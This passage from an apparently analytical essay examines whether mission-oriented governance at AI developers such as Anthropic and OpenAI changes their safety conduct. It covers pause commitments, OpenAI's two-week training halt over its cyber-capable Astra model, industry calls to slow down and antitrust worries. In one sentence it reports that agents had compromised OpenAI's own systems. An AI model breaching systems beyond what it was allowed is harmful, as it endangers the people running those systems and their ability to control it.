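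Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If the company goes ahead with a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the danger rivals already create, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no claim on profit. The old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, did not require the trustees to approve such reasoning. The trustees still depend on the company's own account of the risk, and outside experts review a report only in narrow circumstances.

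Developers without mission guardians also retreated from their commitments to pause. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the safety index, told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had both promised to pause even if competitors did not, and had "voided those commitments entirely." By Nong's account, Anthropic will still consider a pause if its competitors pause too, and OpenAI attached similar conditions. The companies with guardians therefore still differ from those without, but only slightly, because a company that will stop only after its rivals have stopped has promised very little.

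### OpenAI's two weeks

OpenAI has paused some of its development over safety, which it had never done before, according to Fortune (2026). On August 7, 2026, it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its framework required a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company also began monitoring this work more closely, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the work itself.

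OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released the model the same week, with stronger safeguards than before.

This is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up speed for safety while rivals carry on. OpenAI lost money and time by pausing, and its framework contained a clause about competitors that it might have invoked instead. But a company with ordinary shareholders could have had the same motive, because the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, and hardening those systems reduced the risk to the company as well as to outsiders. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the foundation or its safety committee, so it offers no evidence that mission control caused the pause. The pause also lasted only two weeks, so it probably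 never threatened OpenAI's place in the race.

Comparing the two companies' promises with their conduct is confusing, because OpenAI paused despite its weaker wording, while Anthropic withdrew its stronger wording before having to act on it.

### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a slowdown that covered all of them. In July, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. These employees were asking for restraint, whereas OpenAI's employees had used their leverage in 2023 to overrule directors. It is therefore hard to say in advance whether staff influence will weaken a mission or protect it.

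In September the chief executives went further. Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its most advanced models more slowly and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they share the belief that the pace is too fast and that no company can slow it alone. Altman said in an interview with Oreskovic (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*) that the industry had to put competition aside, and he hinted at a coordinated plan.

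Leaders of companies with and without guardians agreed about the danger, but only the two whose companies have guardians made a specific commitment, which was to give evaluators access. That is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, however, and neither man promised to slow down before the others.

If four companies each promise to pause once the other three have paused, all four can keep their promises without anyone pausing. For a pause to happen, one company has to go first or an outside body has to stop them all on the same day. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that no company had offered to go first, and that the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

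An agreement between the companies could solve this, but it would be risky under American competition law. The Associated Press reported that on September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that such work need not wait for one. The subscribers' suspicion has some basis, because companies that agree to release fewer products can often charge more for the rest, and shareholders would gain from that even if the guardians did not. American judges once trusted nonprofit hospitals enough to let some of them merge, and many of those hospitals then raised prices.

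Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Those audits would also have bound OpenAI's rivals, so a company that could not slow down alone should have welcomed them, unless it objected to the details. Still, 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body. Altman had also said that OpenAI now wrote a case for why a training run would be safe before starting any run it expected to improve a model greatly.

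### A small difference, or one that disappears?

The more hopeful of two readings that fit this record is that mission control changes behaviour somewhat. The strongest example from Anthropic came in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. The company gave up a contract rather than allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, which protected outsiders at a cost to shareholders. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints."

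The same events also support the less hopeful reading, that a mission's control over a company weakens when the stakes rise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work by 2026. Anthropic held firm on two forbidden uses, but its technology may still have contributed to harm it did not foresee. Press reports linked it to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the technology, and that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

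The differences between developers seem largest where caution costs little compared with the company's income, as when it means publishing reports, admitting evaluators or losing one contract. They shrink when caution could make a developer fall behind the leaders. Anthropic's promise to pause mattered most in that situation, and the company withdrew it. The earlier example of the manager whose funding was at risk shows the same pattern.

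If that is right, governments shouldn't count on mission control to replace regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest danger of unusual corporate structures may be that they lull regulators into doing less. They suggest using regulation to strengthen the structures, for example by lightening some rules for developers with stronger governance, or by having the government appoint one or two directors. The most forceful intervention so far came from the US Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, days after its release, citing national security.

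It is even harder to tell how much of the difference between developers comes from their ownership. Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they set up the trust, and they might have run the company just as carefully with ordinary shares. Founders' stated beliefs don't settle the question either. Krishan notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, but their companies finished at both ends of the American rankings.

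Researchers who studied thrifts and hospitals could follow hundreds of organizations through a change of ownership. The closest equivalent among leading AI developers is OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which removed the cap on investors' returns and wrote the foundation's power to halt a release into an agreement with the state. Removing the cap should have made the company less cautious, while the agreement should have made it more cautious. Because these changes happened together, and within a year OpenAI also had far more dangerous models and a serious security breach, a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of either change.
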